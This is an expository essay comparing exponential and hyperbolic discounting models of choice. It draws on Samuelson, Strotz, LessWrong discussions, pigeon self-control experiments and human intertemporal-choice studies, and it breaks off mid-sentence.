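# Time-dependent models of human choice and fixed utility functions: what fits behaviour, and what behaviour reveals about preferences

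## What a fixed utility function claims, and where time enters

A utility function gives a number to each outcome a person could choose, with a higher number for the outcome the person would pick. Economists use utility functions to describe how people shop, save and work, philosophers use them to define rational choice, and computer scientists use them to give a machine a goal. In the simplest kind, a fixed utility function, the number depends only on the outcome. A slice of cake has the same value whether it comes now or next week, on a birthday or an ordinary Tuesday, before lunch or after it.

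People often don't seem to choose that way. They set an alarm at night and silence it in the morning, and a meal they would gladly have paid for at noon doesn't appeal to them at two. Several researchers have built models in which time matters. The psychiatrist George Ainslie made the value of a reward fall hyperbolically with the delay before it, steeply at first and then slowly. Control theorists, among them the engineer William Powers, made action depend on the gap between the level a person or animal tries to maintain and the level it currently perceives. Whether such models fit behaviour better than a fixed utility function is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between pigeons, taxi drivers and gym members. The answer also matters to anyone inferring what people want from what they do, since the same behaviour implies different wants under different models.

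### From choices to numbers

Suppose Ann always chooses coffee over tea, tea over water, and coffee over water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 summarise her choices, and so do 100, 5 and −4, because only the order matters. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, restates the general result. If a person's ranking covers every pair of options (completeness) and never runs in a circle (transitivity), then under mild technical conditions some function represents it, and every increasing transformation of that function represents it equally well. A utility function in this sense is an observer's summary of Ann's choices and need not correspond to anything in her head.

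Some patterns of choice can't be summarised this way. If Ann also chose water over coffee, coffee's number would have to be higher than tea's, tea's higher than water's, and water's higher than coffee's, which is impossible. But suppose she chooses coffee over tea at eight in the morning and tea over coffee at nine at night. Either she has contradicted herself, or "coffee in the morning" and "coffee at night" are separate outcomes with separate numbers. We can't tell from her choices alone which description to use, and much of the argument about time depends on that.

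When the options include gambles, the relative sizes of differences in utility become meaningful, not just the ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms, they choose as if maximising the probability-weighted average of a utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, like a temperature scale.

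### Samuelson's discounted sum

The economist Paul Samuelson had tried in 1937 to get numbers with sizes from a different source, the way people spread their spending over time. On Fievet's reconstruction, he imagined giving a person a sum of money at the start of a period and recording how much they spend at each date. He then supposed that the person chooses the spending path that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

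J = ∫ U(x(t)) · e^(−πt) dt

Here x(t) is the rate of spending at date t, U is the utility of spending at that rate, and π is a constant rate at which the person marks down the future. In separate steps, say days, the same idea reads

value today = u(x₀) + γ·u(x₁) + γ²·u(x₂) + …

with γ a number between 0 and 1. The weight that a reward t steps away carries in a choice made now is the discount function, D(t). In Samuelson's model D(t) = γ^t, so each further step of delay cuts value by the same proportion, and economists call this exponential discounting. With γ at one half, a doughnut tomorrow counts for half a doughnut today, and a doughnut the day after for a quarter. The function u has stayed fixed throughout. All of the time-dependence is in the weight.

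The model was meant to infer a person's utility function from their spending. If unspent money earns interest at rate r, a person who spends in the best way will satisfy U′(x) = λ·e^((π−r)t), where U′ is the utility of a little extra spending and λ is a constant. When the interest rate r exceeds the rate of impatience π, U′ must fall over time, so spending rises. How fast it rises shows how quickly U′ falls as spending increases. A record of spending therefore reveals the shape of U, if the person chooses as the model assumes.

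Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that anyone maximises an integral of this form, since it requires satisfaction at each instant to depend on consumption at that instant alone. Craig Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, also finds it odd that one discount function covers every type of good, so that a person who halves the value of next year's doughnuts must do the same for every other good. Nobody expects all goods to have the same value per pound, and it is not obvious why they should all be discounted at the same rate per year. The formula spread because it was simple to work with, and it turned out to have a property that no other discount function shares.

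### Why dated plans hold only under exponential discounting

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who chooses the best plan today, but can revise it later, will still follow it if nothing unexpected happens. He let the weight on a date be any function of its distance from the present, and showed that only an exponential function guarantees that the person sticks to the plan.

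The argument takes a few lines. Let D(0) = 1. Take a smaller reward worth u(x), due in t days, and a larger one worth u(y), due s days after that, and choose their sizes so that the person is exactly indifferent today:

D(t) · u(x) = D(t + s) · u(y)

Now let t days go by. The smaller reward has arrived and the larger one is s days off. If the mere passing of time is not to tip the balance, the person must still be indifferent:

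u(x) = D(s) · u(y)

Divide the first equation by the second and rearrange:

D(t + s) = D(t) · D(s)

This has to hold for every t and s. Setting s = 1 repeatedly gives D(2) = D(1)², D(3) = D(1)³ and so on, so D(t) = γ^t with γ = D(1). Ainslie's hyperbola, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), does not satisfy this condition. Its weight at two days is 1/(1 + 2k), which is larger than the square of its weight at one day, 1/(1 + k)². Someone who discounts this way minds the second day of waiting less than the first, but will mind it more as it gets closer.

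Strotz used calculus to derive the same condition, that the weight must change at a constant proportional rate. In his example, if the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, then a person who divided consumption between those two years in 1956 has no reason to change the division in 1957.

Callender uses a choice between $100 now and $110 in a week to show how someone can make a plan and then abandon it. A person who halves value with every week of delay compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. If both payments are postponed by a week, she compares 50 with 27.50 and still chooses the $100. A second person halves value for the first week of delay but discounts no further after that. He also takes $100 now over $110 in a week, but when both payments are postponed by a week, he compares 50 with 55 and plans to wait for the $110. A week later, if he still discounts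 the same way, he compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. Both people discount the coming week equally steeply, and the first is perfectly consistent, so the second person's reversal comes from his discount rate changing with the length of the delay.

People who foresee this may limit their own later choices. Strotz took his nine-month university salary in twelve monthly payments, even though he lost interest by doing so, and he interpreted Christmas savings clubs and some insurance policies in a similar way. An exponential discounter with nothing to learn has no reason to make such arrangements. Paying to remove one's own options therefore distinguishes the models, at least where neither uncertainty nor convenience explains it.

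The clause "if he still discounts in the same manner" assumes what economists call time invariance, which they distinguish from stationarity and time consistency. Preferences are stationary if adding the same delay to both rewards doesn't change today's ranking. They are time consistent if the person ranks the same two dated rewards the same way on different days. They are time invariant if the person ranks rewards at a given pair of delays the same way whenever asked. Any two of these properties imply the third. Most experimenters ask all their questions on a single day, so they test stationarity and can't observe a reversal over time (as Callender writes, "No time, no reversal"). A failure of stationarity shows a change of mind only if invariance holds.

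Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, ran experiments to separate the properties. At least half of his subjects were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. So many people who looked like hyperbolic discounters on one day did not later reverse their choices, while many of those who did had looked like exponential discounters. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that stationarity has no intuitive appeal. In his example about whether to have wine on day 10, today's self and the later self agree about day 10, even though the preferences are not stationary.

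### Delay, state and date

Time can affect a choice through the delay before a reward, the effect of past events on the chooser's state, and the date itself. These are easy to confuse because they can produce the same behaviour on any one occasion.

Strotz separated delay from date with a glass of champagne on September 26. He might value it differently as the day draws near, because of its distance from the present. He might also value it highly because September 26 is his birthday, in which case its weight doesn't change as it approaches. His formula for the value at time τ of a consumption plan C has a place for each:

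value at τ = sum over dates t of λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t)

The weight λ depends on the distance between t and the present, τ, while the function u can depend on the date t itself in any way. A date-based weight can follow any curve without causing inconsistency, because it gives Christmas and New Year's Eve the same relative importance in June as in December. Callender describes a small group of economists who defend this type of discounting, in which the rate changes over time, for example because a person is mortal and knows roughly how long they have left. If questioned on only one afternoon, such a person can give the same answers as someone who will later abandon their plans.

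A person's state depends on what has already happened. Hunger depends on the last meal, tiredness on the last sleep, and boredom with a song on how often one has heard it. The general form of Strotz's result also lets u depend on past consumption in any way, however complicated, provided that the present date enters only through λ. For example, u could depend on a running average of recent meals that gives older meals less weight. A person can foresee at breakfast that she will want lunch and that, after eating it, she won't want another, so appetites that rise and fall do not in themselves make her inconsistent.

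*Against utility functions*, a 2014 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, describes a robot car whose goal is to drive as many miles as possible. The car looks for fuel when its tank is empty and passes every pump when its tank is full. An observer who recorded only "fuel" and "no fuel" as outcomes would see the car's preference between them reverse within a day. If the outcomes are instead whole histories of the world, a fixed ranking that puts histories with more miles higher accounts for everything the car does.

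All three cases can be repaired in the same way, by adding an argument to u. If u takes the chooser's state or the date as an argument, the ranking of histories stays fixed. If it also takes the delay, some function will describe a hyperbolic discounter perfectly. But that function must contain the present moment τ, and different values of τ give different rankings of the same histories. One can still write it as a single function, but it doesn't determine whether to follow Monday's plan or Tuesday's. Callender considers the ease of such repairs a problem in itself. His favourite ice cream used to be coffee and is now chocolate, but a theorist can reply that his real preference was always for whichever flavour he most enjoys at the time. Any change of taste can be redescribed this way as a constant preference, and no test could show otherwise.

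With enough arguments, a utility function can describe anyone's choices, so whether people have utility functions is a poor question. It is better to ask which arguments the function needs, and whether a person's ranking of the same dated options changes as time passes with no new information.

### The argument on LessWrong in 2010

Several of these points came up in a long exchange that began with Kaj Sotala's post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010). He granted that one could in principle model a person's preferences with an "insanely complex" utility function, but doubted that this would be useful. He thought a utility function suits the design of an artificial agent, where one wants stable and predictable preferences, but is a bad guide to creatures without such preferences.

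He relied on a 1995 passage by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who made three criticisms of utility theory and its many amended versions. They don't explain the motivations that give an outcome its utility. They treat utilities as static, so they can't explain why preferences change. They also leave out deliberation, including the known relations between how long people deliberate and what they choose. Van Gelder observed that all three problems involve time, and wondered whether the fault was fundamental to the framework.

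As an alternative, Sotala described decision field theory, developed by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, which he said he had come across two days earlier. The theory holds that a person's attention shifts among the possible consequences of each option. Each consequence considered strengthens the preference for one option or another, and the person acts when one preference crosses a threshold. A low threshold leads to a quick choice, which tends to favour the status quo. Sotala built the theory up from ordinary expected utility in seven stages, each containing the previous one as a special case. He also noted that it doesn't answer van Gelder's second complaint, because it still assumes that a given outcome, once reached, always has the same value.

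The best early reply to the post came from a commenter who said that a model is worth having only if it predicts better than its rivals, and that simple microeconomics predicts fairly well. For example, people buy less of a good when its price rises. Sotala conceded that treating people as having utility functions is sometimes useful. The commenter's point is fair but limited, because the fall in demand is a fact about groups, and many different models of individuals would produce it.

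Another commenter proposed using Powers's work to explain why people act and Ainslie's to explain how they choose among actions. On this account, people act because a time-averaged measurement of some experience has drifted from its reference value, the level at which they try to keep it. They choose an action by predicting the effects of each option and discounting the predictions hyperbolically. A person who has had little company lately would want company in general, and would then pick the party tonight over the better one next month. The commenter thought this combination described people much better than a timeless utility function does.

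The sketch is attractive because it covers both delay and state and gives each a separate role, but it came with no equations or data. The attribution is also in doubt. Someone replied that they did not recognise the phrase about correcting time-averaged perceptions, if the commenter meant William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory. It seems safest to treat the averaging as the commenter's own proposal until Powers's writings show otherwise. The commenter also used "appetite" for motivation to act in general, whereas Ainslie means a more specific process.

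The longest argument in the thread was about a construction by a commenter called timtyler. It starts with any computable model of a person, however far that model is from utility theory. Given what the person senses, the model produces an action. The construction assigns that action the value 1 and every other possible action the value 0, then chooses the action with the highest value. The result is a utility maximiser that behaves exactly as the original model does, so timtyler concluded that utility-based models are always available and barely more complicated than their competitors.

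A critic answered that one must already know the action in order to assign the 1: "It enables no predictions. It is not a model at all." Timtyler replied, correctly, that he had started from an existing model. If that model predicts well, so does the utility function built from it. But Sotala made the stronger point that the existing model is then the thing of interest, and asked for a case in which adding the utility function helps. Timtyler answered that a common format lets one compare different kinds of agent and apply general theorems to all of them. That may be useful to a theorist, but it gives no reason to think that utility explains anyone's behaviour, because the construction would work equally well for a person who chose by rolling dice, as long as the underlying model included the dice.

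Strotz's theorem, by contrast, has testable consequences. If a person discounts by delay alone, at a constant rate, and her ranking is otherwise steady, she won't choose the larger, later sum in January and the smaller, sooner one in March just because it is March. One careful observation of such a switch counts against the model. Observations don't support a utility function that would have fit any observation.

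### What counts as a better fit

An invented example shows how the models should be compared. Every day for ten days, Ben chooses between an apple and a slice of cake at one o'clock, just after lunch, and again at five. He always takes the apple at one and the cake at five. A fixed utility function must rank one food above the other, so it gets ten of the twenty choices right. A function that assigns 1 to whatever Ben did gets all twenty right but predicts nothing about day eleven. The rules "cake if more than two hours have passed since a meal" and "cake after three in the afternoon" also get all twenty right, each with one adjustable number.

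If Ben has lunch at half past four instead, the hunger rule predicts that he will choose an apple at five, while the clock rule predicts that he will choose cake. His choice will rule out at least one of them, which the first twenty choices could not do.

In the cases that follow, a model should predict choices that weren't used to fit it, with few adjustable parameters whose values stay the same from one situation to the next. The number of parameters matters because extra ones usually improve the fit somewhat, even when they correspond to nothing real. For example, each stage of decision field theory contains the stage before it, so it can never fit the same data worse. Redescribing an outcome after the fact ("he wanted afternoon cake") also adds a parameter and should count as one.

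Whether an experiment can distinguish two models also depends on which choices it tests. Callender compares an exponential discounter with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with someone whose weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.24. The second person is inconsistent in principle, but may never be offered a choice that reveals it. The two models would fit most everyday choices equally well, so a good experiment tests choices on which they disagree. A report that one model "fits" is of little use without the nearest rival's score on the same choices.

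### Predicting a choice and finding a preference

A commenter on Sotala's post asked whether he was talking about modelling what people do or what they value. Sotala said he mainly meant values, though he also had doubts about using utility functions to model behaviour. It is possible to predict someone's behaviour without modelling their values. For example, a tobacconist can predict that a customer will buy cigarettes on Friday without having any view on whether she wants to be a smoker.

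When a person's ranking of options changes over time, even a discounting model that perfectly predicts his choices each year doesn't establish which year's ranking is his own. That takes a further judgement. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the estate and dies within the year, leaving the next in charge. Each brother allocates sensibly by his own preferences, so there is no single answer to what the family wants. Strotz was inclined to trust a man's judgement about how to divide resources among future years, provided that none of those years was very close, but he offered this as a practical suggestion and left the underlying question open.

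Computer scientists face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function, like a utility function, assigns a number to each situation or action, and the agent tries to maximise the total. IRL assumes a rule for how rewards lead to behaviour, called a behavioural model, and uses it to work back from behaviour to rewards. The usual model is the Boltzmann rule, under which a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × value). The person chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is large. If two snacks have values 2 and 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Someone who observes 73% can infer only that β times the difference in value is about 1, so they must assume β to find the difference itself.

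Samuelson's 1937 scheme was already an inference of this type, with spending as the behaviour and the discounted sum as the behavioural model, and it shares the weakness. Fievet notes a later result by the economists Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein that many pairs of discount rate and utility function represent the same preferences over dated rewards. For example, if γ^t · u(x), with u positive, ranks a set of single dated rewards correctly, then so does its square, (γ²)^t · u(x)². No number of choices among such rewards will distinguish a person with γ = 0.9 from one with γ = 0.81 whose utility function is the square of the first person's. The discount rate is therefore not identifiable from these data, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not fix its value.

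A wrong behavioural model does more damage than a missing parameter value. Suppose software infers a person's preferences using a model with exponential discounting and Boltzmann noise, but she discounts hyperbolically. Every morning she resolves to skip the cake, and every afternoon she buys it. The model doesn't allow her ranking to change over time, so the software must treat either the resolutions or the purchases as noise. If its data include only the purchases, it will infer that she wants cake.

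## Pigeons choosing between a small meal soon and a large meal later

A hungry pigeon's choices between sooner and later rewards are easier to study than those of a person who resolves to skip the cake and then buys it. The bird pecks one of two lit keys, receives grain after a delay the experimenter sets, and faces the same choice dozens of times a day. Experimenters commonly keep the bird at 80% of its free-feeding weight, so its hunger changes little between trials. They can then vary the delay while holding almost everything else constant, and so measure the shape of the discount function.

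### From matching to a formula

The work grew out of a regularity that had nothing to do with delay. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein, in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency* (1961), let three pigeons peck at either of two keys. Each key made food available at irregular moments, with its own average interval. Together the keys offered about 40 meals an hour, and Herrnstein varied how those meals were split. A bird that got two-thirds of its meals from one key made about two-thirds of its pecks there. This is the matching law:

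pecks on key 1 / all pecks = meals from key 1 / all meals

The largest departure from matching was about 8%. But the fit depended on a rule that no peck could produce food for 1.5 seconds after a bird changed keys. Without this penalty, two birds that got about 66% of their meals from one key made only 50% and 56% of their pecks there. Herrnstein did not think the birds were comparing the keys. If the rate of pecking on each key is proportional to the rate of food from that key, matching follows without any comparison.

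Shin-Ho Chung and Herrnstein extended the idea to delay in 1967. As Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014), in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, recount, animals turned out to prefer delayed food in inverse proportion to its delay. If preference is also proportional to the size of the meal, we get

value = amount / delay

The formula can't be right at very short delays, because value grows without limit as the delay approaches zero, so a single grain now would be worth more than any quantity of grain a second from now. It also implies that doubling both delays never changes a preference, because only their ratio matters. But *Choice Between Rewards Differing in Amount and Delay* (1980) reports that pigeons' preferences changed when the ratios of amounts and delays stayed constant.

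A small repair deals with both problems:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay and k sets how fast value falls. In this formula an immediate meal is worth A, and a meal loses half its value after a delay of 1/k. At long delays the 1 hardly matters, and value is again roughly proportional to amount over delay. Namboodiri and colleagues credit Ainslie with recasting the 1967 result as a discount function. James Mazur then tested the formula precisely with his adjusting-delay procedure of 1987.

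Mazur's pigeons chose between a red key and a green key. The red key gave 2 seconds' access to grain after a fixed delay, for example 10 seconds. The green key gave 6 seconds' access after a delay that changed many times in a session. This delay got longer when a bird favoured green and shorter when it favoured red. Eventually it hovered around an indifference point, a value at which the bird chose the two keys about equally often. Mazur could then change the red delay, find the new indifference point, and plot one delay against the other.

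Suppose the larger meal is worth three times the smaller one. Write R for the red delay and G for the green delay at indifference. Setting the two values equal gives a different line for each rule:

- amount over delay: G = 3R
- exponential discounting: G = R + a constant
- hyperbolic discounting: G = 3R + 2/k

If the red delay grows by one second, the green delay must grow by exactly one second under exponential discounting, whatever the meal sizes, but by three seconds under hyperbolic discounting, to keep the two options equally attractive. With k = 1 per second and a red delay of 10 seconds, the green delay is 32 seconds under the hyperbolic model. Mazur's lines had slopes greater than 1 and met the vertical axis above zero, a combination consistent only with the hyperbolic model.

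Mazur and Biondi (2009), in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, tested the slopes more thoroughly by offering choices between one and two portions of food, one and three, and two and three. The hyperbola predicts slopes of 2, 3 and 1.5, while the exponential predicts a slope of 1 in all three cases. For both pigeons and rats, the slope depended on the ratio of the amounts, as the hyperbola predicts. The lines also crossed the vertical axis at different heights for the two species, which suggested that food may lose value four or five times more slowly for rats than for pigeons.

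### Where the curves cross

The table compares a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 and an exponential discounter with γ = 0.7. Each chooses between 4 units of food after t steps and 10 units after t + 3 steps.

| Steps until the small meal (t) | Hyperbolic: small | Hyperbolic: large | Exponential: small | Exponential: large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 3.43 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.40 |
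| 3 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.37 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The hyperbolic discounter takes the small meal when it is immediate, is indifferent when it is one step away, and prefers the large meal at any greater distance. The exponential discounter prefers the small meal throughout. Another value of γ wouldn't help. The large meal's value divided by the small meal's is

10γ^(t+3) / 4γ^t = 2.5γ³

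and t has dropped out. If γ is below about 0.74 the small meal always wins, and if γ is above that the large meal always wins.

Adding random error can't make exponential discounting fit the pigeons' choices either. Under the Boltzmann rule, a chooser with γ = 0.7 would pick almost at random when both meals were far away, because their values would be nearly equal, but it would still choose the small meal slightly more often.

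Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, looked for the switch directly. Six pigeons chose between 2 seconds of grain after D seconds and 4 seconds of grain after D + 4 seconds. The experimenters varied D between 0.01 and 12 seconds, gradually raising it for three birds and lowering it from 12 for the other three. The experiment took 320 sessions over 11 months. All six birds began by preferring the small meal at D = 0.01, and all chose the large meal on most or all trials once D was long enough.

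The hyperbola may fail here too. If 4 seconds of grain is worth exactly twice as much as 2 seconds, the switch should come at D = 4 − 1/k, which is under 4 seconds for any k. Ainslie and Herrnstein establish only that the birds switched somewhere between 0.01 and 8 seconds. A bird that switched at 6 seconds would fit the formula only if the last 2 seconds of the larger meal were worth less to it than the first 2.

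When D returned to 0.01 seconds, four birds went back to the small meal, but two kept choosing the large one on every trial. No function of amount and delay alone can explain the change in those two birds' choices, since the amounts and delays were the same as at the start. They had presumably learned something or formed a habit in the intervening months.

*Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices* provides evidence on the other side. Three monkeys chose between a small immediate reward and larger delayed ones, and an exponential curve fitted better than a hyperbola in 85% of cases. However, the margin was small (a median score of 306 against 311, where lower is better). The small reward was also always immediate, so the task never added the same delay to both rewards, which is where the two models disagree most sharply.

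### Birds that remove their own option

Each pigeon in the 1981 experiment made one choice per trial, so the result shows a failure of stationarity but not a change of mind. In two earlier experiments, birds had two chances to choose between the same meals.

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, offered pigeons 2 seconds of grain immediately or 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second delay. The birds always took the small meal. The researchers then added an earlier choice between two keys. After T seconds, one key led to the same pair of options and the other led to only the large delayed meal. When T was short, the pigeons chose the key that led to both options and then took the small meal, but when T was long, they chose the key that led to only the large one.

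With k = 1 and value proportional to eating time, the hyperbola predicts a switch at T = 3 seconds. An exponential discounter would not switch, because its ranking of the two meals doesn't depend on T.

In *Impulse Control in Pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) gave each bird a single key. Pecking it brought a small meal immediately, while holding off brought a larger meal later. Most birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then lit the key in a different colour earlier in the trial, and a peck at that stage prevented the small-meal option from appearing. Three of the ten pigeons consistently pecked early and so had to wait for the large meal.

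Ainslie tested whether those three birds pecked the early key just because they liked pecking or liked the colour. He lit the key when pecking it had no effect on what came later. The birds did not peck it, so their early pecks depended on the consequence.

The other seven birds aren't evidence for exponential discounting. They may never have learned what the early key did, or the large meal may still have been worth less to them than the small one that far in advance. Ainslie similarly argued that because some pigeons learned the habit at all, the results support a theory in which preference changes as time passes.

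In his *Annotated Bibliography* he adds that the learning was robust and that these birds "were motivated to forestall their own future behavior". The experiment does not establish the second claim. An early peck led to a large meal instead of a small one. The large meal was worth more that far in advance, so ordinary learning from reward would strengthen the peck even if the bird did not foresee its own temptation.

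*Commitment using punishment* (1996) describes a weaker kind of commitment. Pigeons could choose in advance to be punished if they later took the small meal. They could still take it, and the ones that occasionally did were worse off than if they had not committed, because they got the punishment along with the small meal.

### Food per minute

The hyperbola describes the choices, but as Namboodiri and colleagues point out, a better fit doesn't explain why an animal discounts at all, or why its k has the value it does. Behavioural ecologists had a possible explanation. A foraging animal should try to get as much food per hour as it can, and that goal can produce a hyperbola without any built-in discounting.

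Suppose there is a fixed gap g between eating one meal and choosing the next. An animal that always chooses a meal of size r after a delay t gets food at the rate

r / (g + t) = (r/g) · 1 / (1 + t/g)

This is the hyperbola with k = 1/g. With a gap of one step, the 4-unit and 10-unit meals give the numbers in the hyperbolic columns of the table. At t = 0, an animal that always takes the small meal gets 4 units per step and one that always waits gets 2.5, so the apparently impatient animal eats more. Its goal is fixed, and its choice changes with t only because a longer wait before both meals changes which one gives more food per step.

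This explanation fails if we take it literally. In the 1981 experiment each trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so taking the small meal didn't bring the next trial sooner. A bird that always waited got twice as much eating time per session, yet all six birds chose the small meal at first. Namboodiri and colleagues cite many other experiments with fixed trial lengths in which animals sometimes passed up the larger reward.

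The commitment experiments raise a separate problem for the idea that pigeons maximise their long-run rate of food. In the 4-or-10 example with t = 6 and a gap of one step, always choosing the large meal gives 10 units every 10 steps, or one unit per step. After six steps, the small meal becomes available. Taking it yields 4 units and saves three steps, worth 3 units at one unit per step, for a total of 7, which is still less than 10. A rate maximiser therefore keeps to its plan and has no need to remove the small option. The hyperbolic discounter compares 4 with 2.5 and switches to the small meal. Rachlin and Green's pigeons removed an option that they took whenever it was available, so maximising the long-run rate can't fully explain their behaviour.

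One response is that animals maximise the rate within a single trial, r/t, and ignore the wait after the meal. Proponents argue that foragers in the wild rarely choose between options that differ in that wait, so ignoring it does them little harm. But r/t is the old amount-over-delay formula, which corresponds to an infinite k, and experiments find finite values.

*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* discusses the possibility that animals instead underestimate the wait after a meal without ignoring it completely. Experimenters usually equalise trial lengths by adding a longer wait after the quicker meal, and an animal may find this variable wait hard to learn. The underestimate would have to be severe. If we count a meal's value as proportional to eating time, but leave eating time out of the trial length, the pigeons in the 60-second trials would have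 chosen the small immediate meal only if they counted the time after food at less than a sixteenth of its real length. Still, there is direct evidence for this idea, because animals discounted less when experimenters signalled how long the wait after the meal would last or marked its end with a small extra reward.

Namboodiri and colleagues have their own proposal, which they call training-integrated maximised estimation of reinforcement rate. The animal estimates its reward rate over a limited stretch of the past and chooses the option that gives the highest rate over that stretch plus the coming delay. Suppose it collected b units of food during the last W seconds. A reward r after t seconds is then worth the same as an immediate reward v if

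(b + v) / W = (b + r) / (W + t)

Solving for v gives

v = (r − (b/W)·t) / (1 + t/W)

The numerator subtracts the food that the animal would expect to collect elsewhere during the wait. The denominator is the same as in the hyperbola, with k = 1/W. Waiting therefore lowers the value of a meal in two ways, because the animal misses other food and spreads its food over more time. An animal that gives too little weight to the time outside the present choice behaves as if W were smaller than it is, and so discounts too steeply.

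This has the advantage of linking patience to something an experimenter can manipulate. I find the numbers for pigeons less comfortable

Trials in the 1981 experiment lasted sixty seconds, and the birds would have taken the small immediate meal only if the window W was about four seconds or less. A window that short would usually contain no food.

Some experiments could distinguish these accounts. If an experimenter lengthens the gap between trials without changing the delays before food, a built-in discount function predicts no change in choice, whereas an animal that takes proper account of the gap should become more patient. Free food during the gap should make a rate maximiser less willing to wait, since it now forgoes more food for each second it waits, while a fixed hyperbola again predicts no change. The effect of signalling the wait after a meal already counts against the idea that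 each animal has one fixed k.

*Rats exhibit similar biases* notes that discount functions and short-term rate rules fitted to delay experiments have failed to predict foraging. The animals usually came closer to the best long-run reward rate when foraging than when choosing between two delayed rewards. A parameter that fits one task well but has to change for another doesn't yet describe a stable trait of the animal.

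### From grain to people

The pigeon experiments show that preferences can reverse in an animal with no language, money or culture, so a theory that explains every human reversal by one of these is at least incomplete. They don't show that human reversals have the same cause. The birds were underfed, the delays lasted seconds, and each bird in the 1981 experiment faced the choice thousands of times, whereas people decide about pensions a few times in their lives.

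Ainslie (2006), in *Motivation must be momentary*, is cautious about comparing animals' choices with people's. Individual differences in k span only single-digit factors among animals choosing food that arrives within seconds, but factors of hundreds among people choosing between sums of money. Although both sets of choices follow hyperbolas, he doubts that one continuous curve runs from seconds to decades, and suspects that different mechanisms take over as the delays grow. People have learned many ways of comparing numbers, and these may influence their answers about distant sums more than any immediate pull of the reward does.

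People can also adapt their discounting to the task, according to *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, and they can foresee a temptation and plan around it. Ainslie thinks the conflict between near and distant interests probably never mattered to other animals outside a psychology laboratory. In people it leads to strategies, so what they choose, or say they would choose, may reflect a strategy as well as the underlying discount curve.

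## People choosing between money sooner and money later

Economists and psychologists mostly study human patience by asking about money. A person chooses between $100 today and $110 in a month, or names the amount in a month that would be as good as $100 today. These questions can cover delays of many years, which experiments with food rewards cannot. For more than forty years, the answers have not fit exponential discounting, and researchers still disagree about why.

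In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981), Richard Thaler asked people to imagine they had won money in a lottery run by their bank and could collect it now or wait. They said how much they would need to receive later for waiting to be as good as taking the money now. For a $15 prize, the median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. With continuous compounding, these answers imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. An exponential discounter would have given answers that imply the same rate for all three delays.

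The hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) comes closer, but no single k fits all three answers. The one-month answer implies a k of 4 per year, the one-year answer 2.3, and the ten-year answer 0.57. k falls by a factor of seven, while the exponential rate falls by a factor of eighteen. Thaler's respondents cared even less about lengthening an already long delay than a hyperbolic discounter would.

Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein looked for reversals with real rewards in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995). In three experiments, they gave 36 people a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, and varied the delay before both. Thirty-four switched from the larger reward to the smaller one as both delays got shorter. This is a failure of stationarity, like the one in the 1981 pigeon study, but it doesn't show that anyone went back on a plan.

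The pattern extends beyond American students. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues, in *The Globalizability of Temporal Discounting* (2022), put questions in local currencies to 13,629 people in 61 countries and found the familiar departures from exponential discounting at consistent rates. People with lower incomes did not differ significantly from the rest, but choices varied with economic inequality and wider financial circumstances. Callender notes that the economist Irving Fisher had earlier allowed that poverty can exaggerate "the needs of the present" and make impatience partly rational, at a time when most economists treated impatience as a character flaw.

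### How much better the hyperbola fits

A hyperbola fits Thaler's three medians clearly better than an exponential curve does, but its error is still large. Dividing $15 by each median gives the value today of a later dollar, which is 75 cents at one month, 30 cents at a year and 15 cents at ten years. When both curves are fitted by least squares, the exponential typically misses these values by about 12 cents and the hyperbola by about 8.

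Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, compared the curves person by person. They asked 31 students at the University of Tokyo to choose between a hypothetical 1,000 yen after a delay and smaller amounts immediately, with seven delays from a week to 25 years. They excluded one student whose answers were too inconsistent to use. For the others, the hyperbola fitted significantly better than the exponential, both for the group's median answers and for individuals. Both curves have one adjustable parameter, so the hyperbola's better fit isn't due to greater flexibility.

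The individual fits matter because averaging exponential discounters can produce a hyperbolic curve. Suppose each year of delay reduces a reward's value by 10% for half of a group and by 50% for the other half. The group's average valuation of a reward one year away is 70% of its immediate value. At ten years, the first half still values the reward at 35% and the second half at almost nothing, so the average is about 17%. A single person discounting at a constant rate would reach that value by retaining 84% each year. The group therefore looks more patient at long delays, even though nobody's discount rate changes.

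Markman, Saruco and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward*, seem to report the opposite result. They gave 28 people hypothetical choices between an immediate reward and 40 euros, or 40 portions of a favourite food, after delays of two days to a year. An exponential model fitted best for both. But the winning model was

V = A · exp(−(kD)^s)

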